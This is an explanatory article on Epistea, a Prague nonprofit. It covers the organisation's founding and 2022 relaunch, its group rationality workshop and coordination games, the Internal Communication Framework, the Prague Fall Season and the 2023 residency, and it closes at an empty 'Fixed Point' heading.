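# Epistea: a Prague nonprofit for rationality training and AI safety support

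## What Epistea is and how it began

Epistea is a nonprofit association in Prague that runs and supports projects on clear thinking and on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Its staff manage a house for coworking and events, run an autumn programme of residencies and events, and handle payments, accounts, visas, travel and conferences for outside projects. All three outside projects on its 2023 list worked on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

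Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, started Epistea in 2019 with a small group of collaborators to research and teach rationality. The pandemic stopped that work within about a year. Irena Kotíková, an organiser of events and workshops, revived the association in 2022, this time as an umbrella organisation for many projects. Most accounts of Epistea's work come from its own staff or people close to them, which matters when judging how well something worked.

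### The ideas behind it

Applied rationality is a set of practical techniques, usually learned at workshops, for forming accurate beliefs and acting on them. The *FAQ* of the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), a camp for teenagers with close ties to Epistea's founder, defines it more plainly as "how to work things out and make good decisions". Much of the field took its model from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a US nonprofit that began in 2012. In one CFAR tool, the "surprise-o-meter", a person imagines an outcome, such as a project having missed its deadline, and notices how surprised they would feel. If they wouldn't be very surprised, they had been expecting the delay without admitting it to themselves.

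Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most. In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, Schubert dates its emergence to around 2010 and points out that anyone who paid $100,000 for a phone on sale for $1,000 would baffle their friends, yet people seldom judge charity that way. Effective altruists do, and many have concluded that existential risks deserve more attention, with advanced AI among their main concerns. AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also includes avoiding harmful side effects and preserving human oversight in its definition.

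People with these worries spend time on workshops about thinking partly for historical reasons. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, founded LessWrong, the main online forum for this kind of rationality, and the two interests have shared readers ever since. There is also an argument for the workshops. A catastrophe from AI would have no precedent, so nobody can learn to prevent it by ordinary trial and error. People have to choose what to work on from arguments and partial evidence, and a mistake in the reasoning may go unnoticed for years. *Announcing a new organization*, published in May 2023 by the people who relaunched Epistea, makes a mild version of this argument: good action on existential risk "often" follows from good epistemics, the habits and methods by which a person or group forms and checks beliefs.

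Epistea's 2019 organisers also argued, in the report on their first workshop, that the problems are too large for any one person to solve and that effective altruist projects had already proved prone to coordination failures. On that view, it isn't enough for each person to reason well alone.

The argument shows that good judgement is valuable, and perhaps unusually valuable for people working on AI risk, but not that a workshop can supply it, or that a month spent on training does more good than a month spent on alignment research. Epistea's staff clearly saw training and alignment research as different activities. When they advertised their 2023 residency in *New wind in rationality's sails*, they compared it to well-known AI safety fellowships but described its focus as epistemics and applied rationality "rather than AI alignment directly", though they were open to projects that served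 both.

### The Prague community

Epistea grew out of a group who had been organising things together for about three years. Members of the local LessWrong group set up the Czech Association for Effective Altruism in the second half of 2016, with help from two Czechs active in student groups at Oxford and Harvard. Their first project was the EAGxPrague conference, which drew over 100 participants. *Introducing Czech Association for Effective Altruism* reports that the conference raised the association's membership from about five to about fifteen.

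The economic reasoning in that account partly explains why Prague later produced an organisation like Epistea. Effective altruists in rich countries often aimed to earn well and give the money away. The Czech group decided this made little sense for them, since a philosophy professor in Prague might earn as little as $18,000 a year. But low wages also made skilled work cheaper. Research, services and events cost less in Prague than in London or Berlin, and flights were cheap enough that the organisers thought even a purely British event might be cheaper to hold there. So they gave donations a low priority and looked for work they could do for the whole movement.

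The first big test was a CFAR workshop in October 2017. CFAR's staff did all the teaching, and the Czech organisers handled all the operations. The workshop filled quickly, and they added a second one. Afterwards the organisers knew of at least seven participants who were working on AI safety or changing careers towards it or existential risk more broadly. They said it was too early to judge the effect. That caution was right, because people who sign up for a CFAR workshop through an effective altruism group may well have been moving towards such work already.

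The group also had trouble relying on goodwill. Its chairman, Jan Kleňha, worked about half-time for most of 2017 with almost no income, and left for a paid post in October. The organisers called their failure to secure enough funding their biggest mistake in building the association. They had also noticed that ten volunteers each giving a tenth of their time got less done than seven such volunteers and one coordinator giving three tenths, although the total hours were the same. Epistea's use of paid operations staff whom many projects can share is a fairly direct answer to this problem, though it would be too simple to say that the problem led straight to Epistea.

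The Czech Association for Effective Altruism's *CZEA Strategy and "Ultimate" Report* (2020) lists an AI alignment summer school, an AI safety camp, CFAR workshops in Europe and a reunion for CFAR alumni among the association's past projects. The association used its spare money mainly to incubate projects too young to win grants.

ESPR, which belongs to the same circle, is a free ten-day camp in England for about 30 students aged 16 to 19. It covers subjects such as game theory, cryptography, judgement under uncertainty and AI. It began in 2016 as EuroSPARC, an offshoot of an American camp, and took its present name the following year. By 2019 it had recently become institutionally independent of CFAR, according to a grant note in Longterm Wiki's *European Summer Program on Rationality*. Kulveit became its director that year and its operations moved to a new legal entity in Prague, according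 to the *FAQs* of PAIR, a sister camp on AI and reasoning. Since 2023 the camps have shared a parent brand, FABRIC, a Prague nonprofit that runs several of them a year in Europe and Asia. ESPR says the alumni community has almost 400 members.

Epistea and FABRIC are separate organizations, though they are easy to confuse because both have taught rationality from Prague and Kulveit had a leading role in each. Epistea did not list ESPR among the projects it ran or supported in 2023. The two organizations share people and, occasionally, teaching material.

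When the organisers of the first Prague Fall Season invited outsiders to the city in 2022, they estimated that about 20 people there worked full-time in or with what they called high-impact organisations, including ESPR, CFAR and the forecasting platform Metaculus. They put the wider effective altruist and rationalist communities at about a hundred people. They called Prague a second-tier hub, smaller than London or the San Francisco Bay Area but probably at least as large as any other in continental Europe. That last comparison looks doubtful, because effective altruists in Berlin replied that a quick count of their own full-timers had reached more than 30. Prague's small number of professionals helps explain why the same names turn up in one project after another.

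### The first Epistea, 2019–2020

Kulveit was central to most of this. The Czech Association for Effective Altruism's group page on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, lists him as its organiser. He was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and now leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) in Prague. According to his PAIR staff biography, he works there on active inference, a theory of how minds predict and act, and on hierarchical agency, the study of agents made up of smaller agents. In January 2025 he posted *Gradual Disempowerment*, about existential risks that could build up through incremental AI development. He also co-founded an IT company, two social businesses and the Czech chapter of Wikimedia, according to the Foresight Institute's page on him.

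Before Epistea existed, an early strategy document of the Czech Association for Effective Altruism proposed holding more applied rationality workshops in Europe, ideally with CFAR, and considering whether to establish a research institution for the most important problems of the long-term future. When Kulveit and his collaborators set up Epistea in 2019, it resembled a modest version of both plans. It was meant to study and teach rationality and epistemics, with a particular interest in how groups reason.

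In the summer of 2019 the team ran one experimental workshop on group rationality, the Epistea Summer Experiment. They planned a series for 2020 and had announced an epistemics workshop in the UK for that May. The pandemic made residential workshops very hard to run, and Epistea had little else to offer. According to its own history, the plans paused and most of the original staff moved on to other projects.

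### The relaunch of 2022

Kotíková came to Epistea from the operational side of the same community. An "Irena" is listed first among the five signatories of the Czech association's 2020 appeal for support. By 2022 she was recruiting staff for the Prague Fall Season, whose organisers were mostly the team behind that year's EAGxPrague conference. She also ran CFAR workshops. When a forum user posted a warning about CFAR, she replied under the name IrenaK that it was fair to post it, but that CFAR was by then quite different from the organisation the critic had in mind.

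In 2022 Kotíková needed a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that can receive and administer money for projects with no suitable legal entity of their own. Kulveit had Epistea, which existed legally but was hardly active. The two agreed to rebuild it as an umbrella organisation for a wide range of projects on epistemics and existential security, Epistea's term for work that reduces existential risk, and to put Kotíková in charge. They announced the new Epistea publicly on 22 May 2023, after it had run its first autumn season.

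Epistea's purpose changed as well as its director. In 2019 it had set out to learn about group rationality. In 2023 it called itself a service organisation and listed fiscal sponsorship first among its services, followed by administration, events and ad hoc help. It kept some programmes of its own and its interest in clear thinking, but much of its usefulness now depended on the quality of the projects it chose to serve.

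Epistea's stated mission is to create, run and support "projects that help with clear thinking and scale-sensitive caring". Scale-sensitive caring means caring more when more is at stake, so that a harm to a million people counts for far more than a harm to ten, even though the two may feel much the same from a distance. Richard Ngo describes a very similar idea in *Scope-sensitive ethics* (2021), an "overall tendency to prioritise actions with bigger effects". He wanted something weaker than utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. A scope-sensitive person can value things other than welfare and follow ordinary non-utilitarian rules in most small decisions, as long as they keep the general tendency. One reader replied that Ngo had reinvented effective altruism, which is about as good a description of Epistea's phrase.

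The phrase also connects the two halves of the mission. If larger problems deserve more concern, then extinction ranks near the top, because it would affect everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later. How high it ranks depends on how much weight one gives to people who do not yet exist, and on whether anyone can lower the risk. Clear thinking is supposed to help with these hard questions.

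Epistea is a registered association, or *zapsaný spolek*, abbreviated "z.s." after its name. An association has members rather than owners, and Czech law does not allow it to make business its main activity. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *Obchodní rejstříky v zemích EU*, associations have their own register within the Czech public register, alongside those for companies, foundations and institutes.

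In May 2023 Kotíková led four full-time staff and four contractors. Jana Meixnerová was head of programmes and worked mainly on the Prague Fall Season. Viktorie Havlíčková was head of operations, with Linh Dan Leová as operations associate. Martin Hrádela managed the facilities at Fixed Point, the coworking house. Jan Šrajhans worked on user experience, Karin Neumanová on interior design, and Jiří Nádvorník and František Drahota on special projects. The staff list resembled that of a venue or conference office, with no research or teaching titles, and it did not include Kulveit.

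He remained connected to Epistea, however. It supported his research group, and in 2025 it was the fiscal sponsor of EXP, a week-long summer workshop in the Czech mountains that he and four others advertised in *Announcing EXP*. The workshop was about how groups can think clearly together, much the same question Epistea had started with in 2019.

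## Teaching groups to reason together

Group rationality concerns how people can reach accurate beliefs together, as well as individually, and coordinate on them. Epistea described it in nearly those terms when it advertised its first workshop in 2019. Even a group of clear thinkers may fail at this, as the example of a court with three judges shows. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

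| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant isn't liable. The inconsistency comes from how the court combines its members' opinions, so training individual judges wouldn't remove it.

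In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks study the general version of this, the idea that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. In their model, scientists repeatedly choose between actions, such as treatments for a disease, and see their own results and those of their closest colleagues. No finite run of results settles which treatment is best. A doctor who never abandons a favourite treatment learns badly on her own, because she may be stuck with the worse one for good. But she can be useful in a community, because if everyone else drops the treatment after a few unlucky results, only her patients can show that it works. Two of the theorems suggest that a community might permit, or even require, every member to use a method that would be irrational for a scientist working alone.

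Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept the theory but are sceptical of claims to have found a rational group with irrational members in the real world. Their main example is cooperation, which can look irrational for each person until one works out their reasons. Epistea's basic case needs only the safer half of the thesis, that good individual reasoners can form a group that reasons badly.

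"Rational" also has a narrower meaning in game theory, where it is usually associated with selfishness. Kugler and co-authors reviewed 25 years of experiments and found that groups come closer to this standard than individuals do, which isn't always to their benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the games they covered, each side gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, but two groups that both betray end up worse off than if neither had. Epistea instead wanted people to become better at acting together.

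### The argument for training groups

Epistea's organisers started from the observation that people use beliefs to coordinate as well as to track the truth. For example, everyone on a team might say that their project will be finished by June. Most of them privately doubt it, but the shared date keeps them working. If one member takes up rationality and announces that they have a one-in-five chance of finishing by then, she may be right, but the team may stop working together. The organisers thought it likely that an aspiring rationalist who decides to "stop bullshitting" loses some of the social tools that people use to cooperate. They asked how this affects coordination and whether anything could be done about it, but left both questions open.

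The mechanism is plausible, but they gave no evidence of how common it is. It also isn't obvious that the team needs the false belief, since its members could commit to aiming for June while admitting that they will probably miss it. Whether that would work depends largely on whether people can keep up their effort towards a goal they openly expect to miss. Some surely can, since people enter competitions they don't expect to win. Rich and Liu's scepticism applies here too. The people repeating the June date may be protecting their funding, in which case they're being dishonest rather than irrational, and better habits of belief won't fix that. Epistea evidently still thought the problem unsolved in 2023, when it invited residency projects on ways to coordinate without false "coordination beliefs".

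The organisers also argued that few techniques exist for groups. They quoted Duncan Sabien, who wrote in *Open Problems in Group Rationality* that there is plenty of literature on what groups do wrong but only scattered traditions, in areas such as management and family therapy, on how to get it right. They added that people knew even less about how to teach the necessary skills.

Some of Sabien's readers thought there was more to borrow than this suggests. Two of them pointed to Koch Industries, and one explained that it pays managers roughly according to the present value of what they manage, rather than for hitting targets. But another reader noted that the rationality community lacks a company's boundaries and goals, so what works in a firm may not work in a looser group. A further reply raised the harder problem that a community builds cohesion by emphasising what its members share,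 but needs people with different viewpoints to find the truth. If that's right, some exercises that make a group closer could also make it worse at noticing its mistakes. Epistea therefore seems to have identified a real gap, which was the lack of something an instructor could teach a loose group of people in a week. That is a narrower gap than "nobody knows how groups should think".

Finally, the organisers argued that group rationality matters for work on existential risk, possibly more than in most other fields. In 2023 Epistea applied this to AI, saying that many potential problems in the transition to powerful AI systems depend on people's ability to think clearly in groups. But a workshop may not reach the groups that do this work, because participants who come as individuals go home to different organisations and have to change the habits there on their own. The experiments that Kugler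 and co-authors reviewed also suggest that two organisations may find it harder to cooperate than two people who have just spent a week together in the countryside.

### Why the organisers chose games

Epistea used experiential education to teach groups to reason together. In this approach, people learn by going through a situation rather than hearing about it. Jirásek and Turčová's *Experiential pedagogy in the Czech Republic* traces the Czech version to *turistika*, a mixture of outdoor and cultural activities, and to scouting, woodcraft and tramping. It took its modern form at the Vacation School Lipnice, which, according to *Výchova v přírodě na kurzech Prázdninové školy Lipnice*, has used its own method for more than 40 years. The school's courses combine games and sport with creative and intellectual workshops, usually in natural surroundings.

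Jirásek and Turčová single out "dramaturgy" as the distinctive Czech contribution. Course designers arrange activities somewhat as a playwright arranges scenes, so that each one prepares people for what comes later. Epistea's team worked similarly. They adapted some activities from the Czech Experiential Learning Centre, whose library runs from outdoor games to deep introspection, and invented others. Then they arranged them into a six-day programme with an overarching plot and a balance of mental and physical strain.

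The organisers chose experiential education because they thought it suited group rationality better than a subject like advanced mathematics, which is hard to experience directly. A person can experience what happens to a team when its members stop trusting each other. This reasoning seems right, since someone can understand from a textbook why fishermen empty a lake and still overfish in the same situation. But the evidence that the method would also work for group rationality was mostly the organisers' own impression from running similar events, some of them for talented high-school students.

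### The Epistea Summer Experiment

The workshop took place in Loutí, in the countryside near Prague, from 28 July to 3 August 2019. Epistea charged 600 euros and invited anyone who couldn't easily afford it to get in touch.

The organisers deliberately recruited people who already knew applied rationality, mainly CFAR alumni and members of Kocherga, a rationalist hub in Moscow. They worried that if the new material didn't work, it could put newcomers off a good idea for years, an effect they called "idea inoculation". They also wanted to avoid bad publicity and to avoid destabilising anyone prone to mental health problems, and they warned everyone that the content was experimental. These were good reasons for recruiting this way, but it meant the organisers tested their ideas on people who already liked this kind of training.

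One activity was a role-playing game about using up a shared resource. A simple version with invented numbers shows what such a game can teach. Five players fish in a lake that holds at most 100 fish. After each round, the remaining fish increase by a quarter, up to that limit. If everyone takes 4 fish, 80 remain and the lake refills to 100, so the players can continue indefinitely. If everyone takes 10, only about 16 fish are left after two rounds, too few for everyone to take 10 again.

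If one player takes 10 fish while the others take 4 each, that player gains 6 extra. The lake starts the next round 7.5 fish short, but all five players share that loss, so the greedy player loses only 1.5. Every player can do this sum, and if they all act on it, they ruin the lake. So far, this is the standard lesson about incentives and shared resources.

The game becomes a problem of group rationality if nobody can see the lake. The players have to estimate the stock from the catches each player reports, and anyone who has overfished has a reason to report less. If the greedy player claims to have taken 4, the group believes the lake is full and keeps its quota of 20 fish. That quota is safe for a full lake, but from 92.5 fish it shrinks the stock a little more each round. The other four players have reasoned correctly from the reports, but the group is still wrong about the stock. To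 do better, they need a way to check reports, or enough trust to make honest reports likely. After a round or two, they will probably feel how quickly they lose trust in each other.

In another game, teams worked on a range of problems while one or two members were secret saboteurs. The difficulty is telling sabotage from ordinary incompetence. Suppose a team of six has one saboteur, who spoils 60% of his tasks, while honest members spoil 30% of theirs. Each member starts with a one-in-six chance, or about 17%, of being the saboteur. If Petr spoils a task, the probability that he is the saboteur rises to about 29%. If he spoils a second, it rises to about 44%, so he is still more likely to be honest than not. Most teams would probably have stopped listening to him by then and lost the benefit of whatever he knows.

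The "trust-o-meter" applied CFAR's surprise-o-meter, in which people ask themselves how surprised they would be by something like a missed deadline, to relationships. Participants tried to notice how much they trusted someone, or how strongly they felt some other social feeling, and to calibrate these readings over time. Trust is harder to calibrate than surprise because a person who distrusts a colleague gives them nothing important to do, and so rarely finds out that the distrust was a mistake.

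The programme also had a few conventional classes, outdoor games and a campfire ritual that the participants prepared. In an exercise called "tea tasting", people tried to put into words what they already half knew.

### The Internal Communication Framework

One of the classes covered a new technique, the Internal Communication Framework (ICF), which Kulveit had developed with help from Nora Ammann. ICF treats a single mind as a group and aims for "internal alignment", in which a person's conflicting motives stop working against each other.

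Epistea said the theory behind ICF came from game theory, multi-agent models of mind, and predictive processing, which holds that the brain works by constantly predicting what it will sense and correcting its errors. *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a series of posts that the organisers recommended, describes the brain as subsystems that communicate partly through consciousness. ICF's practical side draws on Internal Family Systems, a therapy in which people talk with different "parts" of themselves, and Internal Double Crux, a structured debate between two sides of an inner conflict.

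One person usually works through an issue while another facilitates. Someone unsure about a new job might first find a part that wants the job, and give it a name or an image to look at it from outside. They might then notice a second part that fears the work is too hard, and do the same with that. They continue until they feel only curiosity and kindness towards the parts, then let the parts talk to each other. The facilitator keeps the conversation fair and doesn't take sides. People often don't reach the conversation, and the developers don't count this as failure.

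When Epistea reported on the workshop, ICF had no public description because the team was still developing it. The developers have since published a full guide, after sharing the technique with some 60 to 80 people. They assume little about what the parts are like, and they warn users against believing too firmly in fixed, permanent ones. That warning seems wise, since the assumption that a mind has parts may be useful without being true. The published support for ICF is a handful of favourable comments. One 2019 participant told the organisers that it had "succeeded where several similar systems were less successful". ICF is also a technique for individuals, and although people at peace with themselves may make better colleagues, the workshop didn't test that.

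### What participants reported

The organisers considered the workshop a success, mainly because of a survey participants filled in at the end. Half of the participants rated two of the coordination games "extremely useful to improve external coordination". Everyone said they would now feel comfortable asking more people for help with a rationality-related task, about eight more on average, though the organisers called that figure imprecise.

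The second result is more informative because participants could count the new people they could ask for help. But one might expect them to meet about eight such people at any good week-long camp for people with a shared interest, even without lessons in group rationality. The first result depends on participants' guesses about how useful the games would be in situations they hadn't yet faced. The organisers said that the sample was small. There was also no control group, and nobody compared how well teams solved problems before and after the week.

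Epistea promised a follow-up survey on what participants remembered and how they judged the workshop later, but doesn't appear to have published one. The closest substitute is a later comment from one participant, who said the most important things they got from the workshop were two close friendships, one with a collaborator and one with a co-founder. They said they had also gained much more that was harder to evaluate, and would have gone even without the friendships. The instructors liked some of the activities enough to reuse them at ESPR.

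The organisers acknowledged several mistakes. They scheduled the workshop back to back with the Human-Aligned AI Summer School so that people could attend both, which created what they called a "logistical nightmare". They overestimated participants' stamina. They also prepared some activities at the last minute instead of using that energy to run the event more smoothly or to rest.

### Later workshops and the doubts about them

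Epistea planned three workshops in Europe for 2020, with its own team and outside instructors. *Epistea Workshop Series* (nora, 2020) describes the first, which was to run for three and a half days near Oxford in mid-May and cost £400. It was to focus on "epistemics and habits of belief formation", which sounds closer to individual rationality than the 2019 programme was. The pandemic ended the plan, and with it the organisers' hope of gathering more data.

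Two people who had attended earlier workshops commented on the announcement. One called the team brilliant. The other, replying to the copy Epistea posted on LessWrong, had greatly enjoyed the Summer Experiment but was "quite skeptical about value of any rationality workshops" for work inspired by effective altruism. The commenter gave no reasons, but the skepticism is reasonable, since participants could have spent the same week on direct work. Epistea's survey covered only the workshop, so it couldn't show which was the better use of the time.

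The same disagreement came up when CFAR returned to Czechia in autumn 2022. CFAR advertised four free workshops of four and a half days each, the last still to be confirmed, in a village about 90 minutes from Prague. Kotíková led them with a colleague named John, and described herself as a CFAR developer working with other developers and a couple of CFAR's core staff. The workshops were CFAR's, not Epistea's. Epistea later cited CFAR workshops as part of its team's experience but didn't list them among its own projects. The workshops also focused mostly on individuals. Participants were to ask what they wanted and how to move towards it, and the techniques CFAR named included Focusing, a way of attending to vague bodily feelings, and Goal Factoring, in which a person works out which aims an activity serves.

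One commenter on CFAR's announcement was convinced by the available data that a substantial fraction of leading effective altruists had benefited from its workshops, but another, Gregory, was not. Such data are hard to interpret because successful people who say a workshop helped them can't know how they would have done without it.

Gregory's main objection, though, was about safety. He argued that CFAR's failures to protect people, which involved a summer camp for teenagers and which CFAR had itself described publicly, should disqualify it from running intensive residential retreats. A commenter writing on CFAR's behalf replied that it had stopped running programmes for minors, and that adults shouldn't rely on it to vet for an especially safe environment. Kotíková said that the organisers knew about the past mistakes and would reduce the risks as far as they reasonably could. Somebody else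 asked which safeguards were in place, such as a code of conduct or a named person to take concerns to. That was a fair question, and it also applies to experiential workshops, because their organisers set out to give people strong experiences.

Kulveit returned to group rationality with EXP, an independent project planned for June 2025. The organisers worked on it in a personal capacity, and Epistea was only the fiscal sponsor. They expected about 25 participants, who might discuss in the morning how groups handle confusing situations and then face one in a role-playing game that afternoon. This time the organisers said no activity would require high physical fitness.

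## Gathering people in one place: the season, the residency and Fixed Point

One participant in the Summer Experiment most valued meeting a collaborator and a co-founder there. In 2022, Epistea tried an alternative to workshops for bringing such people together. It invited people to spend part of the autumn in Prague, gave them somewhere to work, and held dozens of events.

### What a season is

When Epistea (2023) announced the second Prague Fall Season, it explained that a season creates "an increased density of people in one place" for a limited time. The organisers credited the idea to Elizabeth Garrett, who also applied it to individual lives. A person might focus on their career for some months and then on their health, instead of trying to improve both at once.

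Timing matters because more people can meet when their visits overlap. As a hypothetical example, suppose 52 people each spend four weeks a year in Prague. If they spread their visits evenly, four of them are in the city at any time, which makes six possible pairs. If they all come during the same thirteen weeks, sixteen are there at once, which makes 120 pairs. The thirteen-week season produces five times as many "pair-weeks" (weeks in which two particular people could meet) as a full year of evenly spread visits, without anyone travelling more or staying longer. Most of those pairs will have no reason to work together, though, so a lot depends on who comes.

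People who plan separately can't easily get this benefit, because each wants to come when the others do. The organisers said on the season's first website, Prague Fall Season (2022), that the autumn's events provided a Schelling point, the game theory term for a choice people converge on because each expects the others to make it.

Big effective altruism conferences in London and San Francisco have a little of this effect, since people arrange other meetings around them, but most visitors leave within days. After EAGxPrague in May 2022, the season's organisers thought it was a shame that everyone had come for only a weekend. Two people can discover a shared interest in that time, but they probably can't find out whether they work well together.

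A permanent hub gives people years together. Trajectory Labs, for example, runs a free office in Toronto where more than 30 people work on AI safety and related subjects, though people have to live in Toronto to use it. A season takes a few months at most, but its organisers have to build a community again each autumn from people who mostly don't know each other. A research fellowship also lasts a few months, but it selects people for a particular kind of work. The first Prague season was looser, and some of its residents came without a project.

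The organisers hoped other cities would hold seasons at other times of year, perhaps with a winter one in the San Francisco Bay Area. They thought this might reduce flying and jet lag among people who already travelled a lot, but it would do so only if those people gave up other trips.

### Why Prague, and why not

Part of the case for Prague was its cheap housing, which lets people live longer on their savings while they try something uncertain. Another part was that, according to the organisers, citizens of many countries outside the EU could come and work independently for three months without a visa, and people from Eastern Europe or Asia could often get a Czech visa when they struggled to get a British or American one.

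They also thought Prague was calmer than the main hubs, with less competition for attention, but said that anyone who felt too steady and unambitious would do better in Silicon Valley. They mentioned that Albert Einstein wrote eleven theoretical papers during his 16 months in Prague. They also noted that he had just left a heavy teaching load in Zurich, which may have helped him more than the city did.

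One commenter on the 2022 invitation worried more generally that if funders pay several cities to attract the same people, the cities may just draw people away from each other. Someone who would have spent the autumn working productively in London adds much less by coming to Prague than someone who would have worked alone. The commenter suspected that Prague would mostly draw people from nearby and people without a hub, and suggested giving people without a hub priority for residencies. The leader of a small group far from any hub replied that this described their own application. They wanted to spend some time among people with the same concerns, not to move to Prague.

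Another reply defended having several hubs, even if they compete, because a political quarrel in one American city could damage the whole movement if everyone lived there. That seems a good reason to have strong communities in more than one country, but a weaker reason to hold a season, since most people who come for one go home afterwards.

Rent in Prague is cheap, but the city is far from London and the Bay Area, which have the largest groups of people working on these problems. A resident in Prague mostly meets other visitors and the fairly small local community. Whether that's worthwhile depends on whom the resident would otherwise have met. Epistea doesn't appear to have published where its residents came from, which would have helped to answer the commenter's question.

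### The 2022 pilot

The team decided on the season in May 2022 and opened it in September, choosing to start imperfectly and learn rather than prepare for another year and a half. This meant launching the programme, the house and the revived Epistea at once, and one of the three was always getting too little attention. Kotíková described this in a talk in Berlin in 2023. The lecture notes, *A New Model for Global Community Building*, are second-hand but contain the most detailed figures on the pilot.

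Accounts of the turnout differ. Epistea reported 25 long-term residents and over 300 international visitors. Its *Announcing the Prague community space* (2023) reports that 350 people visited the house. The notes on Kotíková's talk list 27 residents, about 150 visitors the team had tracked, and about 357 people on the season's Slack chat.

These numbers may conflict less than they seem to. The 350 may come from the Slack figure, which is close to it, and if so it probably includes residents, staff and locals. The "over 300" may include people at the four CFAR workshops that autumn, which *2022 Czech Workshops* (Kingsley, 2025) counts among CFAR's successes. The workshops had 137 participants and 19 staff, and adding them to the 150 tracked visitors makes 306. This is only a guess, and it counts anyone who came for both twice. Whether the total includes them matters because the workshops took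 place outside Prague, and someone who attended one might never have worked in the house.

The 27 residents stayed for 9.2 weeks on average, or about 248 weeks in total. That means roughly 19 of them were in Prague at any one time between September and November. The house held 55 to 60 people at its busiest, so more than half weren't residents. The organisers had hoped to bring in an average of 30 to 60 longer-term guests. They may have fallen short, although some non-residents also stayed a long time.

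The residents worked on subjects including animal welfare, forecasting, pandemic preparedness and AI safety. There were more than 70 events, or about five a week, including an AI Safety Camp and a retreat for community organisers from Eastern Europe. This variety gives people a chance to meet others they would not have looked for, but makes it less likely that those working nearby can help with their work. Kotíková said it had been hard to keep the place intellectually stimulating for such a mixed and changing group.

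It isn't clear who paid for the pilot, although the organisers offered residents a stipend and promised to reimburse their travel and accommodation. Kotíková listed the FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, among the funding opportunities that had encouraged the team, but that doesn't show it paid for the season. The exchange went bankrupt in early November, while the season was still running.

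Kotíková's lessons were mostly practical. She thought the team should have set up invoicing, reimbursements and other routines in advance. It also needed written rules on everything from cleaning to how people should treat each other, because a temporary international group has no shared habits. She felt they had been lucky to avoid major trouble. Residents had wanted to know more clearly what the organisers expected of them.

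The published figures give the number of people and events but don't measure the results. Judging the idea behind the season would require knowing how many visitors, a year later, were still working with someone they had first met in Prague, and how many of them would probably have met that person anyway.

### The Epistea Residency

The second season was to run from 1 September to 10 December 2023, although an organiser later gave 15 December as the end date. Epistea narrowed the season's focus mainly to existential security, epistemics and rationality, and asked visitors to share the cost of the house. The season centred on the Epistea Residency, from 18 September to 25 November.

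The residency was much more structured than the first one. Epistea wanted six to ten teams of three to five people, or 18 to 50 residents in all. Each team was to have a project and something to show by the end, such as a paper, a workshop or at least a major milestone. The July call for applications narrowed the number of residents to between 20 and 30, and Prague Fall Season (2023), a later invitation to short-term visitors, gave the expected number as 30.

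Each member had to work on the project for at least 20 hours a week. Over ten weeks, a team of three working the minimum would put in 600 hours, or about fifteen weeks of full-time work for one person. A team could write a paper or design a workshop in that time, but couldn't find out whether the workshop still affected people a year later.

Epistea suggested a wide range of projects, such as rebuilding applied rationality on active inference or on geometric rationality, an approach that favors geometric averages over ordinary ones. If one plan gives two people 5 units of benefit each and another gives one of them 10 and the other nothing, the ordinary average is 5 for both plans. The geometric average, which for two people is the square root of the two benefits multiplied together, is 5 for the first plan and 0 for the second. Using geometric averages therefore makes it harder to justify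 sacrificing one person entirely for another's benefit.

Another suggestion was an AI aid for Double Crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. Suppose two colleagues disagree about whether to hold a workshop, and each would change their mind if they turned out to be wrong about whether past participants kept using what they were taught. They can then ask the participants instead of arguing. An AI system might suggest questions and check whether each person's view really depends on the answer. Other teams might help people resist ideologies, or find simple ways to explain the arrival of powerful AI to the public.

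In its July call, Epistea argued that work on new rationality methods had slowed a lot and become neglected while the rationality community focused mostly on AI risk itself. It thought clear thinking mattered as much as ever, so it concluded that the subject deserved new people. Effective altruists usually ask how tractable a problem is, as well as how important and neglected, but Epistea said little about tractability in the call. CFAR had been developing techniques since 2012. If people left the field for more urgent work, there may be easy progress left to make, but if they left because the techniques had stopped getting better, neglect is a warning. Epistea didn't say which explanation it believed, and a ten-week programme with several small teams was a fairly cheap way to find out.

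The call compared the residency to two AI safety programmes: SERI-MATS, which pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors, and PIBBSS, which Epistea supported. Apart from its subject, the residency differed mainly in taking teams by default and letting them propose their own projects. People without a team could still apply, and the organisers would suggest partners. The tentative list of mentors included Kulveit, Nora Ammann, who had helped develop the Internal Communication Framework, and Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders.

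Teams would get an office, daily lunches, help with travel and housing, and mentoring. The first announcement had also offered optional coaching and at least one retreat, but the July call didn't list either. Funding was less certain than in 2022. CFAR had made a preliminary commitment to pay for part of the programme, and teams would have to apply to it separately. Epistea said it would "possibly" fund travel, accommodation and salaries. Short-term visitors could work in the house but had to cover their own expenses. Two people who read the invitation to visitors asked for a list of that autumn's events, and one had already looked for it on the website.

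Readers of the July call argued about how to tell whether the residency had worked. One hoped that participants would leave able to show concretely that they had become stronger, and that others who did the same training would get the same result. Another replied that demands for quick, measurable results can destroy valuable things. A third said that useful training in this area usually makes some hard-to-measure ability grow faster, say by 80% a year instead of 15%.

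After ten weeks, someone improving at 15% a year would be about 3% better than at the start, and someone improving at 80% would be about 12% better. No test of something as vague as good judgement is likely to detect that difference. After three years, though, the first person would be about 1.5 times as good as at the start, and the second nearly six times. So if the third reader was right, it made sense not to demand proof in November 2023, but the effect should be easy to see by late 2026.

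Epistea doesn't appear to have published a list of the teams or what they produced, so there is no good way to check. Neither the season nor the residency appears to have been repeated.

### Fixed Point

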